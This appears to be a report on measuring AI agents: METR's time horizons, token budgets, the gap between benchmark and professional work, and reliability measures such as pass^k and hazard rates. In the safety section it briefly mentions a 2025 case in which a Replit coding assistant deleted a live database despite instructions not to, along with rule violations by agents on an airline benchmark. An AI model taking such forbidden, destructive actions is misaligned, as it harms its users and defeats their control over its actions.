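Fithian's estimates of ability, α, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly once the two are on the same scale, and more closely than Fithian's own time horizons do. METR's chart is therefore a good record of the systems' relative ability, even in the range where its labels in minutes are misleading.

Repeated runs also add less information than they seem to. All of a system's runs at a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Adding new tasks will therefore narrow the intervals more than adding runs at the old ones. But difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises with task length would make horizons jump without much improvement in the systems.

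Outside METR's suite, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time, using mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by programming. Both curves gave similar horizons and much the same ranking of models, so the exact formula seems to matter less than the tasks and the human times.

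### Token budgets

The evaluator also sets each agent's token budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of this budget in *More compute, more capability* (July 2026). On a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, the best models had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

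Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. That number grows roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which determine a strong model's horizon. In AISI's simulation of a cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

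A failure under a small token budget is hard to interpret, because the agent may have been unable to do the task or may have run out of tokens partway to a solution. AISI recommends testing each model at several budgets and reporting the success rate at each one. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the result is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

Fixed token budgets also hide some of the growth in time horizons, because newer models make better use of extra tokens and a low cap holds them back more. For models released in the year before the study, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. In February, AISI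 used the smaller budget to estimate a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, and acknowledged that the cap understated what the models could do.

A bigger token budget does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. In separate work on difficult cybersecurity challenges, AISI found that the cost of each success first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and then rises, because agents that have already gone wrong keep using tokens. The best models' 14-hour horizon is relevant to an employer willing to pay for up to 50 million tokens on every attempt, including failures, but the horizon drops to two hours if the employer would stop at 2.5 million.

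## Why a benchmark hour is not an hour of professional work

Even a precisely measured time horizon would describe an unusual kind of work. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person who works alone and is new to the project. The tasks are well-defined problems that a program can score. Much of the work employers pay for is different, and agents generally do worse at it.

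This criticism can mean that METR's chart shows the wrong level or the wrong trend. If the time horizon on a firm's own work differs from the one on METR's suite by a constant factor, only the level is wrong. But suppose the horizon doubles every seven months on the firm's work and every 3.6 months on the suite. In three years the firm's horizon grows about 35-fold and the suite's about a thousandfold, so the trend is wrong too and the chart becomes less useful every year.

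### Knowing the code already

A programmer who has maintained a system for years can often fix a fault in minutes because they know where to look. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters using a small set of real issues from METR's own code, which no model could have seen in training. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who normally maintain the code. Agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, which was worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

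A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes would therefore take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours. An agent with a two-hour horizon in contractors' time has a 50% chance of completing jobs that take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours in maintainers' time. These conversions are rough because they are based on a few issues at one organisation.

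METR does not dispute this. Kwa and colleagues define a task's length as the time it takes someone who knows the field but not the particular project, and METR's January note lists the lack of context among the ways its tasks differ from real ones. The contractor is the fairer comparison for judging the agent's ability, because neither has worked on the code before. The labour an agent saves, however, depends on who would otherwise do the job. A firm that would hire a freelancer can use the contractor's time, but a firm that would ask its own programmer should use the maintainer's much shorter time.

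If the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors' and maintainers' times is constant, agents reach a given time horizon 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later when tasks are measured in maintainers' time, or 8 to 15 months later at 3.6 months per doubling. But Kwa and colleagues suggest that the difference may be widest on easy problems. On SWE-bench Verified, where task times were estimated for someone who already knew the code, time horizons doubled every 70 days, about half the 143 days on METR's own suite for models from 2024. Measuring in maintainers' time therefore gives shorter time horizons, but the limited evidence suggests that they grow faster.

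### Messy tasks

Tasks at work are also messier than tasks in a test. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the problem is novel and whether the environment changes during the task. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. An agent can therefore be much more likely to finish one job than another, even if both take a person three hours.

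The researchers then found that success rates had risen at similar speeds on the less messy and more messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is evidence that agents have improved at more than tidy problems.

It covers a limited range of mess, however. Every task came from METR's suite, and a program scored them all. Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, describes the tasks in most AI benchmarks, including METR's, as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. When Kwa and colleagues read failed runs, they noticed that agents struggled most where they got no clear feedback or had to find information nobody had given them. The firm's database script could easily involve both. A blank field might mean that a customer has closed an account, which the agent would learn only by asking the sales department, and the script would run without errors whether or not it asked.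 Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the full range of a software engineer's tasks.

### Code that passes its tests but nobody would use

Automated tests check what a program does. The people who maintain it must also be able to read it, change it later and trust that it hasn't broken anything the tests don't cover.

METR first looked at this difference in 2025, using code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its staff reviewed four of the changes that passed the tests and found none acceptable. Four is a very small sample. Even if 35% of such changes were acceptable, a reviewer would reject four in a row about 18% of the time. The tasks were also large, with human solutions changing more than 500 lines of code on average.

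METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a later, more careful study. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and a maintainer who accepts it merges it into the main version. METR hired four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five models, released between 2024 and September 2025, had written for 95 problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or asked for further work, and gave their main reason.

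Maintainers can disagree with each other about good code, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure to adjust the agents' results:

adjusted merge rate = share of the agent's changes that maintainers would merge / share of the human changes that they would merge

Suppose an agent's code passes the tests on 60 problems out of 100, and maintainers would merge it on 24. Dividing 24% by 68% gives an adjusted merge rate of about 35%, 25 percentage points below the test score. The real average gap was 24.2 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

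Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. The mix of failures changed as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 the merge rate hardly rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Tidying up a working fix is usually less work than writing one, so an employer would notice this improvement, but neither the merge rate nor the test score fully shows it.

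METR warns against reading the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments from the maintainer and revises the code. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. However, METR made the review easier for agents by asking maintainers not to penalise changes without new tests. It found automatic tests rejecting good work on only one of the 27 problems it examined. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may be smaller for models from late 2026.

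METR also compared how fast the two measures were rising. In the table, a positive figure in the last column means the merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, and the standard error roughly indicates the uncertainty.

| Analysis | Gap between test score and merge rate (points) | How much more slowly the merge rate rose (points per year) | Standard error of the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|
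| Main analysis | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without the 68% adjustment | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that led at their release | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Only the scikit-learn project | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Only the Sphinx project | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |

The gap in level is large in every row. The difference in growth ranges from strongly positive to negative, depending on which models and projects are included, and METR calls it only weak evidence that merge rates are rising more slowly.

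Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has built a benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's changes. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) call it the first benchmark to do so. METR had asked real maintainers the same question three months earlier, but in a single experiment that others cannot easily rerun on a new model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a copy of an open-source project and one issue to resolve, and works on it alone. Grading combines tests that the agent cannot see with a list of criteria written by a maintainer. The criteria cover whether the change behaves correctly, leaves existing features intact, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

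Cognition released a new version, *FrontierCode 2.0*, in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. The benchmark concentrates on hard problems, so this score doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of the model's everyday work. Grading against a fixed list of criteria is more consistent than the grading by METR's maintainers, but it can miss a fault that the list's writer did not anticipate.

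Better scoring solves only part of the problem because, as METR points out, any task that a program can grade can also be used to train a model. AI companies train models on large numbers of such tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to write gradable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own, and it considers that hard to do.

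### Tasks that call for judgment

Choosing a research direction is harder to score than a piece of code, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tests some judgment of this kind, chosen for its importance in AI research. In one task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

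Newsroom America, drawing on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

This improvement is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for METR to use. Models have still improved at this task, so the results do not support a claim that judgment has stayed the same. They also don't give a rate of improvement to compare with a doubling time, because the distance from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit.

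METR is cautious about the trend for the same reason. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Human scoring is slow and expensive, and the scorers' standards may change as they see better work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations but thought much more work was needed.

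### Other kinds of work

Most of METR's tasks involve software, so a horizon measured on them is weak evidence of what agents can do in office work that requires using a screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimated horizons on nine other benchmarks. For most of this work, METR combined published scores with estimates of how long the tasks take people and ran no new tests.

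Some benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to fit both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. For these, METR assumed the same slope as in its own suite, about 0.6, and solved for the horizon that would produce the published score. For instance, if every task takes a person ten minutes and an agent passes 23% of them, the horizon is two doublings below ten minutes, or two and a half minutes. If the assumed slope is wrong, the estimated horizon can be badly wrong too, especially when the horizon is far from the length of the benchmark's tasks.

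In science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was typical of this group. When agents had to use websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent with a 100-minute horizon in programming would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on this work.

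Inaccurate mouse clicks explain some of the difference. OSWorld, which tests agents that see images of a computer screen, traced 75% of the failures it examined to such clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure as text, so better clicking might not be enough.

Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming, but they were growing about as fast. At one doubling every four months, growing by that factor takes about two years, which matches METR's estimate of how far computer use lagged behind. Growth was slower for self-driving. METR used a separate method for Tesla's driver-assistance software and found about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. At that rate a horizon grows eightfold in five years, while one that doubles every four months grows more than 30,000-fold.

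In some kinds of work, length hardly affects difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4% about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, the model's time horizon would exceed 1,000 minutes. This would not mean that it could replace more than 16 hours of work, because a person can skip to the relevant scene. METR found that the prices of freelance programming jobs were a similarly poor guide to difficulty. It recommends reporting plain success rates in such cases.

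The benchmarks leave out a great deal of paid work. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the tests cover hardly any of their main skills. Physical work is even further from what the benchmarks test. In a January note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An employer therefore needs a horizon for the particular kind of work, but nobody has measured one for most occupations.

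### When a task takes weeks

As time horizons grow, an hour of work becomes a less clear unit. Debugging is hard to split among several people, but a job that would take one person a year almost always has parts that different people can do at the same time.

*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a forum copy of Cotra's March essay on AI forecasts, argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. A simple browser game that one person can write in a day would be awkward to share out because its parts affect one another so much. A month-long project can gain from a written design and a division of labour. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many person-months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture before a breakthrough may be an exception.

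Suppose building an online shop takes one programmer 100 hours: 10 to plan it, 80 to build eight separate parts and 10 to join them together. Eight programmers could finish it in about 30 hours by building the parts at the same time. A difficult proof might also take one person 100 hours, but a team would need about as long because the work can't be split into parts. Both are 100-hour tasks on METR's scale. If the shop project can be divided up, by the agent itself or by other agents, an agent that can reliably do 30 hours of connected work might complete it but still have little chance of completing the proof.

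METR's Tom Cunningham has therefore suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, instead of how long one person would need. The choice has hardly mattered so far because the two times are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly for longer tasks. If agents' horizon in team time keeps growing exponentially, their horizon in one person's time may grow faster than exponentially, because each extra hour of team time corresponds to more and more hours of individual work. The chart would then bend upwards even if agents kept improving at connected work at the same rate.

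In the extreme case, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would carry it out, and good records would mean that none of them had to remember the whole project. Cotra doubts this would fully work. People working on a project benefit from understanding its wider purpose, and breaking a six-month project into pieces clear enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so this approach could work for many software projects.

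Clear instructions also matter a good deal. By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Both projects had unusually precise specifications. Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such tasks, while METR estimated the best agent's horizon at about 12 hours.

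METR's January note raises a further ambiguity. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who works on a project for three years with regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job without feedback. METR's tasks cannot distinguish these cases because none involves a conversation with a person. Most work that lasts for months does, so a firm that sees "100 hours" on a chart needs to know whether the tasks used to measure it included such conversations.

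### Is the trend wrong as well?

METR's figures are too high for most professional work. The contractors' times, the maintainers' decisions and the results on computer use all support this, and METR accepts all three. Precisely specified projects are the main exception. The evidence on the trend is much weaker. METR wrote in 2025 that it did not know whether benchmarks and real tasks differ by a constant factor or improve at different rates, and later studies have not settled the question.

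AI may be improving faster at some kinds of work than at others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that recent training has not focused on, though it had too little earlier data to be confident. A firm whose work is hard to check may therefore see slower progress than METR's recent doubling times imply. This is a stronger reason to doubt that the latest, fastest trend applies to all work than to doubt that the slower trend since 2019 does.

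Comparing rates also requires a common scale, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has none. No measure of AI guarantees that every extra point or doubling means the same improvement, in the way that every extra degree on a thermometer means the same rise in temperature. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down therefore depend partly on the chosen measure.

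Even a solid finding in METR's study of maintainers that merge rates gain fewer percentage points per year than test pass rates would not show that the horizon for mergeable code doubles more slowly. Suppose that horizon is always an eighth of the horizon for code that passes tests, so both double at the same rate, and suppose the slope is 0.6. When the test horizon is one hour, the agent passes the tests on 50% of one-hour problems and maintainers would merge its work on 14%. Three doublings earlier, the figures were 14% and 3%. The pass rate has therefore risen by 36 points and the merge rate by only 11, although both horizons have doubled three times.

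A direct test would need to measure time horizons for real work in the same way over several years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons for real work are far shorter than METR's trend implies and that the gap is widening. But the growth comparison covers only June to October 2026, which is too short to establish a different long-run rate.

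## Reliability over repeated attempts

Most employers need an agent that fails less than half the time, though how much less depends on the job. One option is to give the agent shorter tasks, using its time horizon at a higher success rate, such as 80% or 99%, as a guide to how short they must be. Another is to run the agent several times on the same task to see whether it can repeat its successes.

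### Horizons at 80% and 99%

On METR's success curve, the example agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 97 minutes, which is eight hours halved 2.31 times. Its 99% horizon is 2.4 minutes, which is eight hours halved 7.66 times (ln(0.99 / 0.01) / 0.6).

A simpler curve gives longer horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by h, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

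S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is its 50% horizon. The horizon for a success rate p is the task length at which S(t) = p, which is h × log₂(1/p). The same agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, so its 80% horizon is about 155 minutes and its 99% horizon is about 7 minutes.

| Success rate | Horizon on METR's curve | Horizon on the half-life curve |
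|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28 hours | 16 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 97 minutes | 155 minutes |
| 90% | 38 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds | 42 seconds |

On either curve, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a full day's work is 99% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes.

A plausible explanation for the half-life curve is that a task is a chain of steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Doubling the length would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This would explain why an agent that can do a one-day task can't simply do a two-day task as two one-day tasks. It would also suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

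Ord drew half-life curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal statistical test, that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. The half-life curves match the 80% horizons less well. On a half-life curve, the 50% horizon should always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, and Ord put the difference from 3.1 down to noise.

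In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that the agent has not failed yet. Fergus Hamilton had fitted a curve that lets this rate change during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the half-life curve, and if κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found a κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. For the agent with the eight-hour horizon, a κ of 0.9 gives an 80% horizon of 136 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over four minutes. A κ of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 73 minutes and a 99% horizon of 25 seconds. METR's curve falls inside both ranges. The 80% horizon is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two and the 99% horizon by a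 factor of ten, even if everyone agrees on the 50% horizon.

### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish whether an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. This limits what can be concluded from Hamilton's result, which seems to mean that failure does become less likely.

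Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of two hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours. The agent's risk of failure stays constant during each task. Overall, it succeeds at 73% of two-hour tasks, 58% of four-hour tasks and 45% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, doubling the length from two hours to four would square the success rate, from 73% to 53%, and doubling it again would reduce the rate to 28%. The decline is slower in this example because, as tasks get longer, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, and its remaining successes come mostly from the easy ones, whose success rate falls more slowly.

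Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent's runs at any one task will tend to have the same outcome. Zhao used this consistency to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard rate falls during a task. For the five leading models tested on METR's original suite, the rate appeared to rise.

That conclusion also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each step needs the previous answer. The model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain went on to 48 steps. Most of this drop seemed to come from the longer lists of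 numbers in the instructions.

These were not agent tasks, so nobody yet knows whether the hazard rate rises or falls during real work. An employer can still use the fitted curve to predict success on a typical task of a given length, but the answer matters more when deciding whether to split up a long task. When Zhao gave the model the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct midpoint, its error rate fell back to the level of short chains. An employer could split a long project in the same way, provided somebody checks the work at the halfway point.

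### Why there is no measured 99% horizon

METR publishes 80% horizons but no 99% ones because its task suite is too small. It estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, and arithmetic supports this. An agent that succeeds at 97% of tasks has a 40% chance of passing 30 in a row, so a perfect score on 30 tasks is weak evidence of 99% reliability. Given 300 tasks, the same agent would almost certainly fail several. Even an agent that is 99% reliable would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time.

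The tasks must be varied because rare failures may all come from one unusual kind of problem. If the suite has 300 similar tasks and none of that kind, the agent will look more reliable than it is.

Measuring a 99% horizon requires tasks that are almost free of faults. If 2% of the tasks have a wrong answer key or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR points out that every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The same fault rate hardly affects a 50% horizon. The tasks would also have to be very short, because the strongest agents' 99% horizons are probably only minutes long. METR finds that short tasks are harder to design and that it is harder to time people on them reliably.

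One weakness of the published 80% horizons is that they come from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizons. If a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. Moss claims for a different reason that the published 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of ten. As Zhao explains, Moss distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from a task drawn at random, which may be unusually hard, and the two have very different 80% horizons.

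METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has done so. If it is right, the example agent's 80% horizon will reach eight hours after 2.3 more doublings and its 99% horizon after 7.7. That would take about eight months and a little over two years, respectively, at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 16 months and four and a half years at the older pace of seven months. The 99% estimate is much weaker because it extrapolates far beyond the success rates that METR can measure.

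### Passing once and passing every time

Averages over many tasks also hide whether an agent can repeat a success. Researchers use two measures for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has a chance p of success in each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Evaluators calculate these measures for each task and then average them over the suite. They don't know p, so they estimate the measures from the number of successful runs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran each question six times and calculated what share of the possible sets of four runs contained only successes. Six runs give 15 such sets. If a model was right in five of the six runs, five of the sets leave out the failure, so its pass^4 on that question is 33%, although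 it was right 83% of the time.

Two agents with the same success rate can score very differently on these measures. For example, one agent might have a 50% chance of solving each task, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Agent | Success rate | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Always solves half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |

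The agent with an even chance of solving each task is the better choice if someone can easily recognise a good result, because a few more tries will usually produce one. The agent that always solves the same half of the tasks is more useful for a task that must be done every night without supervision, as long as the employer knows which half.

GPT-5 lay between these extremes. It passed every run on a third of the tasks near its horizon, failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of passing each run on the mixed third, its pass^4 was about 35% and its pass@4 about 65%. The true pass^4 may be lower, because each task was run only a handful of times. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass six runs in a row 53% of the time, and would then appear never to fail.

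Other models also fall between two extremes, one where all tasks of a given length are equally hard for the agent and one where the agent always passes or always fails each task. Zhao reports a calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's data to find the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, this four-in-a-row horizon was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, so an eight-hour horizon would shrink to about three and a half hours. If the tasks were equally hard, METR's curve would put it at only 70 minutes, and if the agent always passed or always failed each task, it would stay at eight hours.

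Pass^k measures the chance of completing the same task k times in a row, not the chance of completing k different tasks. If an employer picks four tasks at random, each of the two agents in the table has a 6% chance of completing all four. The dependable agent has an advantage when the same task comes up again, or when the employer has learned which tasks not to give it.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

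An agent that passes a task every time in a test may still fail when a customer words the request differently, or be confident when it is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a broader definition of reliability, taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and proposes twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

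Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The second was τ-bench, in which an agent deals with airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. On the full set, agents had looked more overconfident than they were, because the answer key marked some of their correct work as wrong.

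The researchers measured **consistency** by running each task five times. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs the agent passes, so five passes or five failures score 1, four passes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Scores were low for all models, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

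An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score of 1. If it improves to solving a task four times in five, its score falls to 0.36, even though it is more useful. Agents may therefore have become more useful during the two years in which their accuracy rose and their consistency scores stayed flat.

**Robustness** is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the rate under normal conditions, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed at random or data arrived in a different format. Rewording the instructions lowered scores more, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search. The tool failures and format changes in the test were fairly mild, which may partly explain why models handled them better than rewording.

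For **predictability**, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. A well-calibrated agent succeeds at 80% of the tasks where it gives a confidence of 80%. But calibration isn't enough. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its owner has no idea which results to check. The owner also needs discrimination, which means higher confidence on the successes than on the failures. The researchers combined the two in a Brier score:

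predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails scores 0.97.

Calibration has improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. For most models, even on τ-bench, accepting only the most confident results was hardly better than choosing at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is a serious weakness for anyone who hopes to check only the results a model is unsure of.

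For **safety**, a language model checked the records of the runs for broken rules, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.98. Even with a score that high, one of the violations could be a disaster. In 2025, for example, a coding assistant made by the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues therefore left safety out of their overall score, so that good results on other measures could not hide such cases. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and their most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong.

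The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily on both. The researchers conclude that reliability lags behind capability. The results for individual measures support this for discrimination and sensitivity to wording, but the overall comparison is less convincing because accuracy and the reliability score have no common unit. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and included none of the leading models from late 2026.

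Reliability needs a separate measure because two agents with equal accuracy can differ a great deal in how predictable their failures are. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, and that consistency is not always desirable, for instance in an agent that helps people brainstorm.

### Humanity's First Exam

The strongest recent models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published a test of 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. The models answer without tools, so the test measures the models themselves, not agents.

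On the main measure, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed only 86% of families on average.

| Model | Right on one try | Right four times on the same question | Right on all 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
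| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Across all 18 models, inconsistent answers account for about half of the shortfall on the strict standard, and questions that a model always gets wrong account for the rest. The five models' fall from an average of 97% on a single try to 86% may therefore not be due to inconsistency alone. Inconsistency matters much less for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which lost only 0.3 points from repeating the same question. Most of its drop came from having to get four different questions right. It got a few questions wrong nearly every time. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have completed only about 70% of families. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, was much more erratic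 and lost 14 points from repetition alone.

A user would still have trouble predicting these failures. Among the top 12 models, most question families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four questions, even though all four required the same skill. A user who saw a model answer the other three correctly would have good reason to trust it with the fourth.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, and more reasoning did little to prevent this. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Agents that work by looking at a screen need the same kind of perception, so one misread image could cause a long task to fail.

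The exam exaggerates how often models make simple mistakes in everyday use, because its writers kept only questions that at least one of their test models had failed. Most of the 18 models in the results came out after the writers had finished, so the questions were not chosen to defeat those models. However, the questions still concentrate on known weak spots.

### People fail too

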